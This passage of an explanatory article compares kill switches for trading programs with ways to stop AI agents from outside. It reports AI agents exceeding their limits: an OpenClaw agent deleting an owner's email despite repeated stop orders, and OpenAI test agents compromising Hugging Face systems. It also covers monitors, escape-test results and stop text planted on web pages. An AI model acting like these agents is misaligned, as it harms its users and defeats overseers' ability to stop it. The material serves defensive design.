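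That condition determines who controls the stop, but a stop can meet it and still share components with the program it guards. Knight was both the broker and the operator of the faulty program, so exclusive control would not have helped if the limit had run inside the router. When Knight reviewed its compliance with the rule, its staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

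The European Union's equivalent is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6. Article 12 requires a "kill functionality" that allows a firm to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the venues it uses. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind each order, which lets it stop one strategy and leave the others running.

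Article 21 extends the requirement to brokers whose clients send orders directly to the market. These brokers must be able to block or cancel those orders automatically. A related rule in the handbook of the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, requires exchanges to be able to suspend a member's access and cancel its orders themselves. The European approach therefore puts a stop at the firm, the broker and the exchange. But Article 12 does not specify where the firm's own kill function must run, so a cancel button inside the trading program could apparently satisfy its wording.

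### What inspectors found in 2025 and 2026

Some of the gaps in Knight's controls still appear at other firms. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, describes firms that left certain order types out of their price checks, as Knight had. Some ran several separate control systems without considering the total across them. Others let an exchange or trading system set their financial limits without any input from the firm, which gives up the direct and exclusive control that the rule requires. FINRA gives no counts, so the report doesn't show how common these faults are.

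The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) is more favourable. All ten trading firms it examined had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. Many firms ran these controls on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm's gateway. Knight needed a check at roughly that point. However, some firms had not documented who was responsible for the controls. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) discloses that the regulator used attestations, or formal assurances, to ensure that two of the ten made progress. The regulator worked from the firms' self-assessments, data and meetings, and does not describe deliberately breaking a strategy to test the stop.

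ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, draws on a 2024 review by national authorities. Most firms had built in pre-trade controls, but their practices were "not always robust". The briefing recommends that firms check the running total of child orders against the parent order, in case the program that sends them gets stuck in a loop, which is almost exactly what happened at Knight.

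ESMA also wants "hard blocks", limits that traders can't override on their own, and says firms should have these "hard coded within an algorithm" where possible. That would keep a trader from tampering with the limit, but a bug in the algorithm could then disable it. Power Peg's counter was a limit built into the algorithm in this way. A firm that follows ESMA's advice should keep a second copy of the limit at its gateway.

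### A countdown held by the exchange

The kill functions in these rules need a person or program to issue a command. Many exchanges also offer stops that work without one. With *cancel-on-disconnect*, the exchange cancels a trader's open orders when the connection drops. Exchanges may also use a countdown timer, which cancels the orders unless the trader keeps resetting it.

Kraken's *Cancel After* documents the timer of a cryptocurrency exchange. It works as follows:

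1. The trading program sends a request with a timeout, such as 60 seconds, and a countdown starts in the exchange's trading engine.
2. The program sends the request again every 15 to 30 seconds, and each request restarts the countdown.
3. If the countdown reaches zero, the engine cancels every order in the account.
4. The timer then stays off until the program sends another request.

A program can also turn the timer off by sending a timeout of zero. Kraken's *Cancel All Orders After X* gives an example in which a request arrives at 17:41:56 and the exchange replies that it will cancel the orders at 17:42:56. Suppose the program sends its next request at 17:42:26, which moves the cancellation to 17:43:26, and crashes a second later. The orders stay in the market for another 59 seconds, and anyone can trade against them at prices that may be out of date.

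Within the recommended range, a shorter interval lets the program lose more requests before the countdown ends. If it sends a request every 30 seconds and one is lost, the next arrives just as the 60-second countdown ends. If it sends one every 15 seconds, it can lose two in a row and the next still arrives with 15 seconds left.

The fourth step is a weakness because a frozen program may recover after the timer has expired and resume trading without restarting the timer, which leaves its new orders unprotected. A separate guard can run the timer instead, and the guard may not need permission to trade. On BitMEX, another cryptocurrency exchange, a key with permission to cancel orders is enough, according to *Dead Man’s Switch Enabled for API Keys With ‘Order Cancel’ Permissions*.

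Other exchanges set different triggers and exceptions, as described in Cboe's *Automatic Cancel on Disconnect or Malfunction*, CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect*, TMX's *Cancel on Disconnect* and the documentation of Deribit, which trades cryptocurrency derivatives:

| Exchange | What triggers the cancellation | Orders that stay in the market |
|---|---|---|
| Kraken | No new request before the countdown ends | None |
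| Cboe, US shares | No message for two heartbeat intervals, at least 10 seconds in all | None |
| CME Group, futures and options | An involuntary loss of connection | Orders meant to last beyond the day |
| TMX, Canadian shares | An involuntary loss of connection | Orders meant to last beyond the day; some orders for the close |
| Deribit | Any end to the session, including a normal logout | Orders the trader has not tagged for cancellation |

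TMX's version also blocks new orders on the affected connection, which makes it closer to a full stop. CME Group says it can close a firm's port while the firm's orders are still working. If the firm has not enabled cancel-on-disconnect, the firm must then cancel them with one of the exchange's other tools or by telephone.

### How often silence is a false alarm

A crashed program and a faulty network both produce silence, so a guard that acts on silence will sometimes act for no reason. Suppose a guard expects one heartbeat a second, the network loses each one with probability *p*, and the guard trips after *k* misses in a row. A false alarm starts when one heartbeat arrives and the next *k* are all lost. If the losses are independent, the average time between false alarms in seconds is

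1 / ((1 − *p*) × *p*^*k*)

With 1% of heartbeats lost:

- Three misses: 1 / (0.99 × 0.01³) = about 1.01 million seconds, or 12 days
- Five misses: 1 / (0.99 × 0.01⁵) = about 10.1 billion seconds, or 320 years

Waiting two more seconds appears to make false alarms 10,000 times rarer. An engineer who trusts this result will choose five misses and expect no false alarms.

Networks rarely lose messages independently, because a congested link or a restarting router loses many in a row. Exchange connections also usually run over TCP, which resends lost data and delivers everything in order, so one lost packet can delay all the heartbeats behind it.

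To include bursts, let *r* be the chance that a heartbeat is lost when the one before it was lost. Bursts of loss then begin at a rate of *p* × (1 − *r*) per second, and a fraction *r*^(*k* − 1) of them last for at least *k* heartbeats. The average time between false alarms becomes

1 / (*p* × (1 − *r*) × *r*^(*k* − 1))

The network loses 1% of heartbeats overall in every row of this table:

| Chance that another loss follows a loss | Trip after 3 misses | Trip after 5 misses | Trip after 10 misses |
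|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 12 days | 320 years | 3 trillion years |
| 10% | 3 hours | 13 days | 3,500 years |
| 50% | 13 minutes | 53 minutes | 28 hours |

In the bottom row, the average burst lasts only two seconds, yet the 320 years have shrunk to less than an hour. Treating losses as independent is the same mistake as assuming that two channels in a process plant fail independently. The average loss rate is nearly useless for choosing a timeout. An engineer needs a record of how long the gaps on the connection last, including the rare long ones. If a router takes 20 seconds to restart once a month, any shorter timeout will cause a false alarm every month, however good the line is otherwise. Cboe tells its members to choose their heartbeat interval based on the delay and reliability of their own connection.

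False alarms can also use up the protection. Chainstack, a company that sells access to blockchain networks, documents a similar timer on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid that can fire only ten times a day and is then unavailable until midnight UTC. At one false alarm every 13 minutes, a trader would lose the timer after a little over two hours.

### Live connections and open positions

None of these timers would have stopped Knight. Its router never went silent, and it was sending more messages than usual.

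A timer can miss even a program that has frozen. Trading software often sends heartbeats from a separate *thread*, a part of the program that runs alongside the rest. If the strategy hangs, that thread can keep sending them, much as the timer interrupt kept resetting Toyota's watchdog. Under Cboe's rule, any message from the member counts as a heartbeat, so the thread could keep a frozen strategy's orders in the market indefinitely. The program should restart the exchange's countdown only at the end of each complete pass through the strategy loop, after it has received fresh prices and checked its position against the broker's record. Even that would not have caught Power Peg, so a trader needs limits on orders and positions as well as a timer.

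Cancelling orders also leaves existing positions open, such as the trading agent's 5,000 falling shares. The kill function in RTS 6 cancels only unexecuted orders, while most of Knight's loss came from shares it had already bought or sold short.

Cancelling every order may leave the agent less protected. Traders often place a *stop-loss*, an order to sell if the price falls to a certain level. If the agent's connection drops while it has a stop-loss resting at the exchange, a timer that cancels every order in the account removes the stop-loss too, and the agent still holds the shares with nothing to limit the loss. CME's exception for longer-lasting orders lets a trader keep a stop-loss in place through a disconnection.

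A guard could also sell the positions, which traders call *flattening*, but a false alarm would then cost much more. A trader whose orders are cancelled by mistake can re-enter them and loses only a place in the queue. If the guard sells shares by mistake, the trader pays to sell them and again to buy them back. It therefore makes sense to cancel orders after a short silence and flatten only after a longer one, or after a second source confirms the problem.

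### A watchdog without its own way out

QGTM.AI, an automated platform that trades commodity funds, by default with simulated money, has published its design in unusual detail. It has a watchdog in a process of its own, and *Dead-Man Switch Independence (P0-7)* describes how the watchdog works:

1. About every 10 seconds, it asks the platform's *API*, the interface through which other programs send it requests, for the state of the trading program.
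2. If the trading program's heartbeat is out of date, or the API does not answer, the watchdog decides to flatten.
3. It sends the flatten request to the platform's API.

The design fails in the case where the API does not answer. The watchdog correctly treats this as an emergency, then sends its request to the interface that has just stopped answering. It has a separate process, but no separate means of acting. Going through the likely faults:

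| Fault | Does the watchdog detect it? | Can it flatten? |
|---|---|---|
| Trading program hangs, API still works | Yes | Yes, if the API can send orders without the trading program |
| API stops answering | Yes | No |
| Server loses power | No, because the watchdog runs on the same server | No |
| Trading program runs but makes bad trades | No, because the heartbeat is current | No |

An older watchdog inside the trading program has the opposite weakness. In the diagrams in *Architecture*, it sends its emergency orders straight to the broker, but it shares a process with the program it guards. According to the *QGTM Operator Runbook* (2026), this watchdog should now trip only if something blocks the program for more than 300 seconds. If the watchdog runs as an ordinary task in the same program, it can't act until the block ends.

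The platform also runs an external check every 15 minutes, but it only sends an alert. For a full stop that avoids the API, the *Kill Switch Runbook* tells the operator to shut down the trading program and then cancel orders or close positions directly at the broker. That route is independent, but it only works if an operator is awake to use it. The design handles restarts well because the trading program must compare its positions with the broker's record before it opens new ones.

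QGTM has also had unnecessary stops. According to the operator runbook, a "flatten cascade" on 13 May 2026 was the main reason the broker's records flagged the account for frequent day trading. The runbook now advises operators to avoid emergency flattening. The platform also used to flatten when its strategies produced no trading signals for several cycles, but its developers have since reduced that response to a warning.

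The simplest improvement would be to give the separate watchdog its own key at the broker so that it can send orders there directly. *Hardcoding Institutional Paranoia*, a hobbyist's plan by logicfortress, goes further by running the watchdog on a $35 computer with its own battery and mobile connection. The computer checks the trading machine every 10 seconds and, after three missed heartbeats, sends a command to cancel all orders without going through that machine. This covers a power cut or a dead API but not bad trades, and it leaves positions open. If the small computer fails, no cancel command is sent, so a countdown timer would be a useful addition where the broker or exchange offers one.

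QGTM's published test instructions include a dry run that checks whether the watchdog classifies problems correctly. A better test would be to shut down the API while the simulated account has open positions, then check the broker's own records to see whether the positions close.

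## AI agents: stopping from outside the agent's own process

A broker can stop a trading program because every order passes through the broker. An AI agent may read email, edit files, run commands and call several companies' services within a minute, so there is often no single outside party that can block everything it does. When something goes wrong, users tend to use the nearest control, the chat window where they give the agent instructions.

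### An inbox in February 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Summer Yue, who, according to Fortune (2026), directs alignment and safety research at Meta, asked hers to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so, but it began deleting her mail.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts and described her screenshots on his weblog. At 6:01 pm she typed "Do not do that", a minute later "Stop don't do anything", and a minute after that "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands that searched for old messages and moved them to the trash. Yue ran to the Mac mini hosting it. She later wrote to the agent that she couldn't stop it until she "killed all the processes on the host", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs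 to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. She lost hundreds of emails, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

Yue explained that the same task had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the agent's software shortens the conversation to a length the model can process. The shortened version left out her instruction to wait. Because this limit on the agent was in the same memory as its work, a routine operation removed it, much as the trading agent's helper function overwrote its `halted` flag.

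### What happens to a typed "stop"

In an agent like OpenClaw, the strategy loop is an ordinary program built around a language model. The program sends the model the conversation so far. The model returns text, which may include a request to run a command, known as a *tool call*. The program runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything to the model again.

A typed "stop" becomes more text in the agent's conversation, alongside the original task, the contents of emails and the results of earlier commands. Models usually follow a clear instruction to stop, but nothing prevents them from making another tool call in their next output.

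The message may also arrive late. OpenClaw's *Queue steering* describes how the program handles a message that a user sends while the agent is working:

1. The model asks for one or more tool calls.
2. The program runs the whole batch.
3. The program collects any messages that have arrived in the meantime.
4. It adds them to the conversation and calls the model again.

A typed message therefore can't interrupt a command that is already running, even if that command is a loop through thousands of emails. The delay may have been longer in February. *Streaming and queue mode*, a set of third-party notes from March, describes a default setting that held messages until the agent had finished its whole turn. If Yue's copy used that setting, the model may not have received any of her orders while it was deleting emails.

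OpenClaw also has a stop that bypasses the model. The program compares each incoming message with a list of stop phrases and aborts the run if one matches. The code change that followed the incident, OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, shows that the earlier list had six entries: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The whole message had to match an entry, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. PC Gamer quotes a reply telling Yue that "stop" on its own would have worked. None of her three orders matched the old list, so if she was running a version with that list, all three went to the model as ordinary text.

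The developers soon added "stop don't do anything" and "stop openclaw" to the list, along with "do not do that" (OpenClaw, 2026). The new entries match what Yue typed almost word for word. Like AECL's first patches to the Therac-25, they address only the failure already seen, and the next alarmed user may type something else. Stopping on any message that contains "stop" would catch more emergencies, but it would also abort the run when someone wrote "don't stop until you've finished". OpenClaw's web interface has a stop button, which avoids this problem.

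Both the button and the phrase list depend on OpenClaw's main program, the Gateway, so neither works if the Gateway hangs. OpenClaw's *FAQ* tells users to stop commands left running in the background by asking the agent to kill them, so that request goes through the model.

### Stop signs on web pages

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* measures how well a stop works when the model has to read it and comply. In its benchmark, KILLBENCH, agents carry out harmful tasks on test websites, and the second page they open contains text meant to halt them. The researchers tried four kinds of text on several models and tested whether each text disrupted an agent doing legitimate work.

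| Text on the page | Harmful runs stopped on first reading | Legitimate tasks still completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 79% |
| Text chosen by a search program to persuade models that the task is illegitimate | 47% | 22% |
| Direct command to halt | 46% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning citing real laws | 23% | 1.6% |
| String of characters optimised by computer | 4% | 48% |

The middle column averages thirteen combinations of model and set-up, and leaves out runs in which the model refused the task before seeing the text. The last column covers only GPT-5.2. The most effective texts stopped fewer than half of the harmful runs on average and also stopped most of the legitimate ones.

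Results ranged from an average of 46% for GPT-5.2 to 9% for Gemma 4. When the agent's own instructions were to ignore such signals, the most effective text stopped only 16% of runs. Even these figures are optimistic for a real website, because the researchers made sure that the agent saw the text, while an agent in ordinary use might never open the page.

The benchmark covers the case of a website owner dealing with someone else's agent. The owner can't reach the computer the agent runs on, so a text that works half the time may be worth having, though the site can also refuse the agent's requests if it can identify them. The agent's operator has better options, which the researchers did not measure.

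### Five ways to stop it from outside

In an *infrastructure-level stop*, the operating system, network, credential service or another outside system stops the agent without its cooperation. The table starts with the stop closest to the agent.

| Stop | What it halts | What can survive | What it may share with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the process and its children | The agent's programs on one computer | Scheduled jobs; automatic restarts; tasks given to other machines | Operating system; user account |
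| Halt the container or virtual machine | Everything running inside it | Copies elsewhere; files on shared disks; automatic replacements | Physical computer; management software |
| Block tool calls at a gateway | New actions that pass through the gateway | Requests already sent; commands already running; other routes | Network; sometimes the computer |
| Revoke credentials | New access to the services concerned | Tokens already issued; other logins; jobs a service has accepted | The login service |
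| Cut the network or power | Outside contact, or everything on the machine | Work on other machines; anything that starts when power returns | The operator's own remote connection |

Killing a process works even if the program has hung, but on most systems it does not kill the other processes the program started. All Things How's *How to Stop the OpenClaw Gateway Safely* warns that ending the Gateway the wrong way can leave its subagents running, so the operator has to kill the whole group of processes. The guard that does this should run under a different user account, since an agent that can run commands can usually kill any process belonging to its own account.

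Scheduled work can restart an agent after an emergency stop. OpenClaw stores its schedule in a database, so jobs survive a restart, according to its documentation. OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026) add that a September version also resumes some interrupted tasks. Resuming work automatically is useful after a power cut but dangerous after an emergency stop. Nous Research's Hermes agent leaves interrupted scheduled runs paused until an operator reviews them, as a process plant does after a safety shutdown. Putting the computer to sleep may only postpone the work. According to Anthropic's February description of its Cowork agent, quoted by Willison, the agent skipped scheduled tasks while the computer was asleep and ran them when it woke.

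A container isolates a program and its files from the rest of the computer, and a virtual machine simulates a whole computer. Halting either one also halts any child processes inside it. Large installations often use management software that replaces a halted container within seconds, so the operator has to set that software to run zero copies of the container.

Neither stop reaches tasks that the agent has handed to agents elsewhere. Logan Kelly of Waxell, a company that sells controls for AI agents, writes that a stop has to pass down the same chain of delegation as the work did. One way to ensure this is with expiring permissions, like the one the trading agent's guard kept renewing. Suppose each agent renews the permission of the one below it, and each permission lasts 30 seconds. If the agent at the top stops running, an agent three levels down can keep working for up to 90 seconds.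 If a central service outside the agents renews every permission instead, the operator can stop the whole chain within 30 seconds.

A gateway sits between the agent and its tools and can refuse requests. MuleSoft sells one whose operators can stop a single request, a conversation, one agent or everything a customer runs. They can also cut an agent off from its language model. Without the model, the agent can't choose another action, but a command the model has already started will continue. GoClaw's *Panic Stop*, the documentation of a smaller agent project, also lists network requests already sent among the things its stop can't recall. A gateway stops only the traffic that goes through it, so the operator has to close the other routes.

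Revoking credentials works wherever the agent is running. Yue could probably have used her phone to remove the agent's access in her email account settings, without running to the Mac. But revocation may not take effect immediately. After login, a service issues a temporary pass called a *token*, and many services accept it until it expires without checking whether anyone has revoked it. If tokens last an hour, a token has 30 minutes left on average when the operator revokes the login. With five-minute tokens the average is two and a half minutes, but an outage of the login service then stops every healthy agent within five minutes. Some tokens last much longer. The timeline OpenAI published after a security incident in July 2026 includes access tokens that were valid for a year.

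Each agent also needs its own login, because an operator can't revoke a shared login for one agent without cutting off the others. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one login for an internal software store.

Cutting the network doesn't stop the agent from damaging files on its own machine, and may disconnect the operator monitoring it. Cutting the power stops everything on that machine, whatever state the software is in. Neither affects a server the agent has rented from another company. Customers of a cloud provider can't cut the power themselves, so they have to use the provider's control panel, and the agent must not have the login for it.

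Each way of stopping an agent misses something, so an operator usually needs several. If the agent is acting on outside services, it makes sense to revoke its access first, since that also blocks any copies that use the same login. The operator can then disable schedules and restarts, kill the processes, and check the services' own records for further activity. If the agent is deleting local files, it makes sense to kill its processes first.

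In a second article, Kelly points out that kill switches decay because nobody uses them in normal operation, while a bug in a rate limiter shows up within days. A useful drill would give a harmless agent a child process, a scheduled job and a delegated task, then stop the agent. Once its longest-lived token should have expired, the testers would check for anything still running.

### A gate on the only path

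The stops above depend on somebody noticing a problem. A gate that has to approve each action can refuse a dangerous one before it happens. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, describe a program of this kind and argue that it needs four properties:

1. **Process separation.** The gate runs in its own process, and the agent can't change its code, settings or stored data.
2. **The only path.** Every consequential action must pass through the gate before it takes effect.
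3. **Failing closed.** If the gate is unreachable or gives an invalid answer, the action doesn't go ahead. If the gate is missing at start-up, the agent doesn't start.
4. **Outside evidence.** Every approved action goes into a log that outsiders can check, signed with a key that the gate does not hold.

The second property matters most in practice. Dobrin and Chmiel compare their kernel with products from Galileo and Microsoft that check an agent's actions only when the agent's own software calls them. If a fault skips that call, the check never runs, as in the first version of the trading agent. The fourth property helps investigators discover that the gate has gone wrong, but does not stop an action that the gate has wrongly approved.

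Part of the third property has a computer-checked proof. The proof of the running code covers a *circuit breaker*, which decides whether to send a request to the kernel after recent failures. When the breaker is closed, requests pass normally. After repeated failures it opens and refuses them. After a cooling-off period it allows a trial request, and in this "half-open" state it refuses any others. A proof tool called Kani checked every combination of inputs:

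| Breaker | Cooling-off period over? | Trial request under way? | Can a request pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Either | Either | Yes |
| Open | No | Either | No |
| Open | Yes | Either | Yes |
| Half-open | Either | No | Yes |
| Half-open | Either | Yes | No |

Three states and two yes-or-no questions give 12 combinations. A request that passes still needs the kernel's approval. The proof is sound but narrow, because it assumes that the breaker has correct information about the kernel and doesn't show that the kernel approves only safe actions. Dobrin and Chmiel also proved a more general fail-closed rule for an abstract model of the gate. They tested the signatures, the log and the rules that decide on each action, but did not prove them correct.

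The main test connected the kernel to a self-modifying program instructed to escape its controls. Of 1,000 attempted changes, 704 targeted the safety-critical core, and the kernel refused all of them. It allowed the other 296, which were harmless. With the kill switch on, the kernel refused a further 300 changes, including 91 harmless ones.

The self-modifying program was a deterministic "world model", not a language-model agent, so the test provides little evidence about how the kernel would handle the variety of actions a language model can produce. The 704 refusals are also not independent evidence, because a fixed rule refuses the same kind of change every time. The inventors ran the test themselves and had not yet commissioned an outside attack. They checked only the kernel's decisions, not whether approved changes took lasting effect.

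The design assumes that the computer running the agent is trustworthy. If the kernel runs on the same machine, it shares a fault containment region with the agent for power and hardware. Failing closed makes many shared faults safe, since a failed kernel approves nothing, but it also stops every agent that depends on the kernel.

The kernel needed testing after deployment as well as before. When the developers rewrote it in a new programming language, the old and new versions gave identical results on 1,000 test requests. After deployment, a daily comparison found nine differences that their earlier sampled tests had missed.

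### Agents that report while hung

Operators with dozens of agents also need to know which ones have stopped working. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for the heartbeats that agents send to a status server. The proposal is an October draft and has not been approved as a standard.

Each agent declares a heartbeat interval of 1 to 300 seconds. The server marks an agent "unreachable" if it receives nothing from that agent for 2.5 intervals. This takes 25 seconds with a 10-second interval and twelve and a half minutes with the longest. The factor of 2.5 tolerates one lost heartbeat but not two in a row.

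That is reasonable for a dashboard but risky as an automatic trigger for killing agents. If 1% of heartbeats go missing at random, an agent with a 10-second interval will look dead about once every 28 hours. A group of 50 such agents will produce a false alarm about every 34 minutes. Bursts of lost heartbeats would make this worse, as with the timers on exchanges.

As in trading, a separate thread can keep sending heartbeats after the program hangs, so the draft recommends sending them from the agent's main loop. It also describes an optional progress counter that the agent increases after each step, such as a model call or tool call. If the counter doesn't change for a set time while the agent has a task in progress, the server marks the agent "stalled".

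The counter would detect an agent waiting forever for a reply, but not one doing the wrong thing, because each tool call that deleted more of Yue's email would count as progress. The agent itself reports the counter and the state of its tasks, and the server doesn't expect progress from a task waiting for approval. A faulty agent could therefore look healthy by miscounting or by reporting that it was waiting for approval.

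ASP lets an operator or a separate monitoring program mark an agent as "quarantined", a label that the agent can't remove. Other systems have to act on the label by sending the agent no more work or blocking its access. The operator can also revoke the credential that the agent uses to send reports. The server then receives nothing from the agent and marks it unreachable. It would be dangerous to assume that an unreachable agent has stopped, because it may still be running and holding its other credentials.

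### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that the company had received warnings earlier but had not acted firmly enough on them:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a test and advise that they need not stop it |
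| 5 July | After an outage, staff take the affected internal service offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects it to Hugging Face and begins containment |

The failure on 27 June came in deciding what to do after the problem had been detected. OpenAI now uses automated monitors to look for signs of deception, sabotage and similar behaviour, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI now expects the staff who receive the page to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

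Under this rule, staff stop the activity when in doubt, which is a fail-safe default. But if nobody responds to the page, the activity still continues. OpenAI is building a system that would end a test automatically in that case, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes its goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". CyberScoop reported that unresolved alerts would pause work automatically, but OpenAI's own report describes this as a duty of staff. The rule could also fail if staff treat real but apparently harmless activity as a false alarm, since the staff who responded in June knew the activity was real.

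The two 30-minute periods could total an hour. On 11 July, agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38, and by 05:04 its credentials were on a message board that other agents could read. Even if an alert had started at 04:38, the pause could easily have come after the credentials had spread. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in, which would have been early enough. That is plausible, but it is OpenAI's own judgement, made after it had studied the incident.

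The monitors partly depend on the agents they watch, because they read the *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. This text may not reveal what the model is about to do. The monitors also examine the agent's actions, and OpenAI is adding sensors on the computers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had previously monitored only its "highest risk workloads" closely.

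OpenAI is also developing a tool to halt tests across the company by type of agent, task or workload. It should use credentials and systems that the tests can't reach, because in June agents gained administrator access to a service inside the research environment.

### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able, where appropriate, to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. The article doesn't require the stop to be independent of the system, so a button inside the agent's own program could apparently comply as long as it worked. In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). A law that requires only a means of stopping would allow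 a control like the one that failed Yue. OSHA's definition of a limiting device for robots would be a better model because it requires the device to be independent of the control program.

### Damage before the stop

A common objection to kill switches is that they don't undo harm. Halting OpenAI's agents on 20 July could not undo their earlier download of four private code repositories from Hugging Face. When a single action, such as publishing a secret, can do serious and permanent damage, it has to pass a gate or get a person's approval first.

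When damage builds up gradually, the total depends on how fast the agent acts and how long it takes to stop. An agent that deletes one email a second will delete 180 in three minutes and 3,600 in an hour. If the email service limits it to ten deletions a minute, the totals fall to 30 and 600. The service has to enforce the limit, because an agent that has lost an instruction to wait could also lose an instruction to go slowly.

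Making actions reversible can help more than stopping them sooner. The commands in Yue's screenshots moved messages to the trash, and Gmail keeps trashed messages for 30 days. If the agent has permission to move mail to the trash but not to empty it, the owner has weeks to restore the messages even if the stop comes an hour late.
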